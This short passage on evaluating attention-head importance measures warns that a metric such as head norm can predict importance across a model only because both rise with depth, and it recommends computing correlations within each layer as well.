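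A measurement can also predict importance across a whole model but fail within each layer. If late heads have larger norms and matter more, the norm will predict importance over all heads even if it can't distinguish the more important heads within a layer. It would then be no help in choosing which four heads to remove from layer 20. Calculating the correlation within each layer as well as over the whole model would reveal the problem.
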